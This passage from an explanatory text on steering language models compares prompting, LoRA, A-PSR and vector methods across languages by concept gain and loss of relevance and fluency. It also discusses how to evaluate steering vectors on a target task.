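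Yang and colleagues also tested the methods on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how much three ratings, each on a scale of 0 to 2, changed for the smaller model. Each cell gives the change for English first, then the average change for the other languages.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
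| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Trained vector | 0.71 / 0.68 | 0.54 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.52 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The mean difference's effect on the concept transferred perfectly, but its side effects more than doubled. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the English test prompts, which may account for part of this increase. Similarly, Goyal and Daumé found that the intended effect survived a change of inputs better than the behaviour that was supposed to stay the same.

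The main risk with a vector computed on general data is that its designers may confirm that the concept appears on the target task without noticing that the answers have become less useful. To test the vector on that task, they need to use the task's own measure of success and compare the steered model with an unsteered one and with one given an instruction in the prompt. The instruction doesn't always work better than steering. In RealControlBench, it was no more dependable than the vectors on maths problems.
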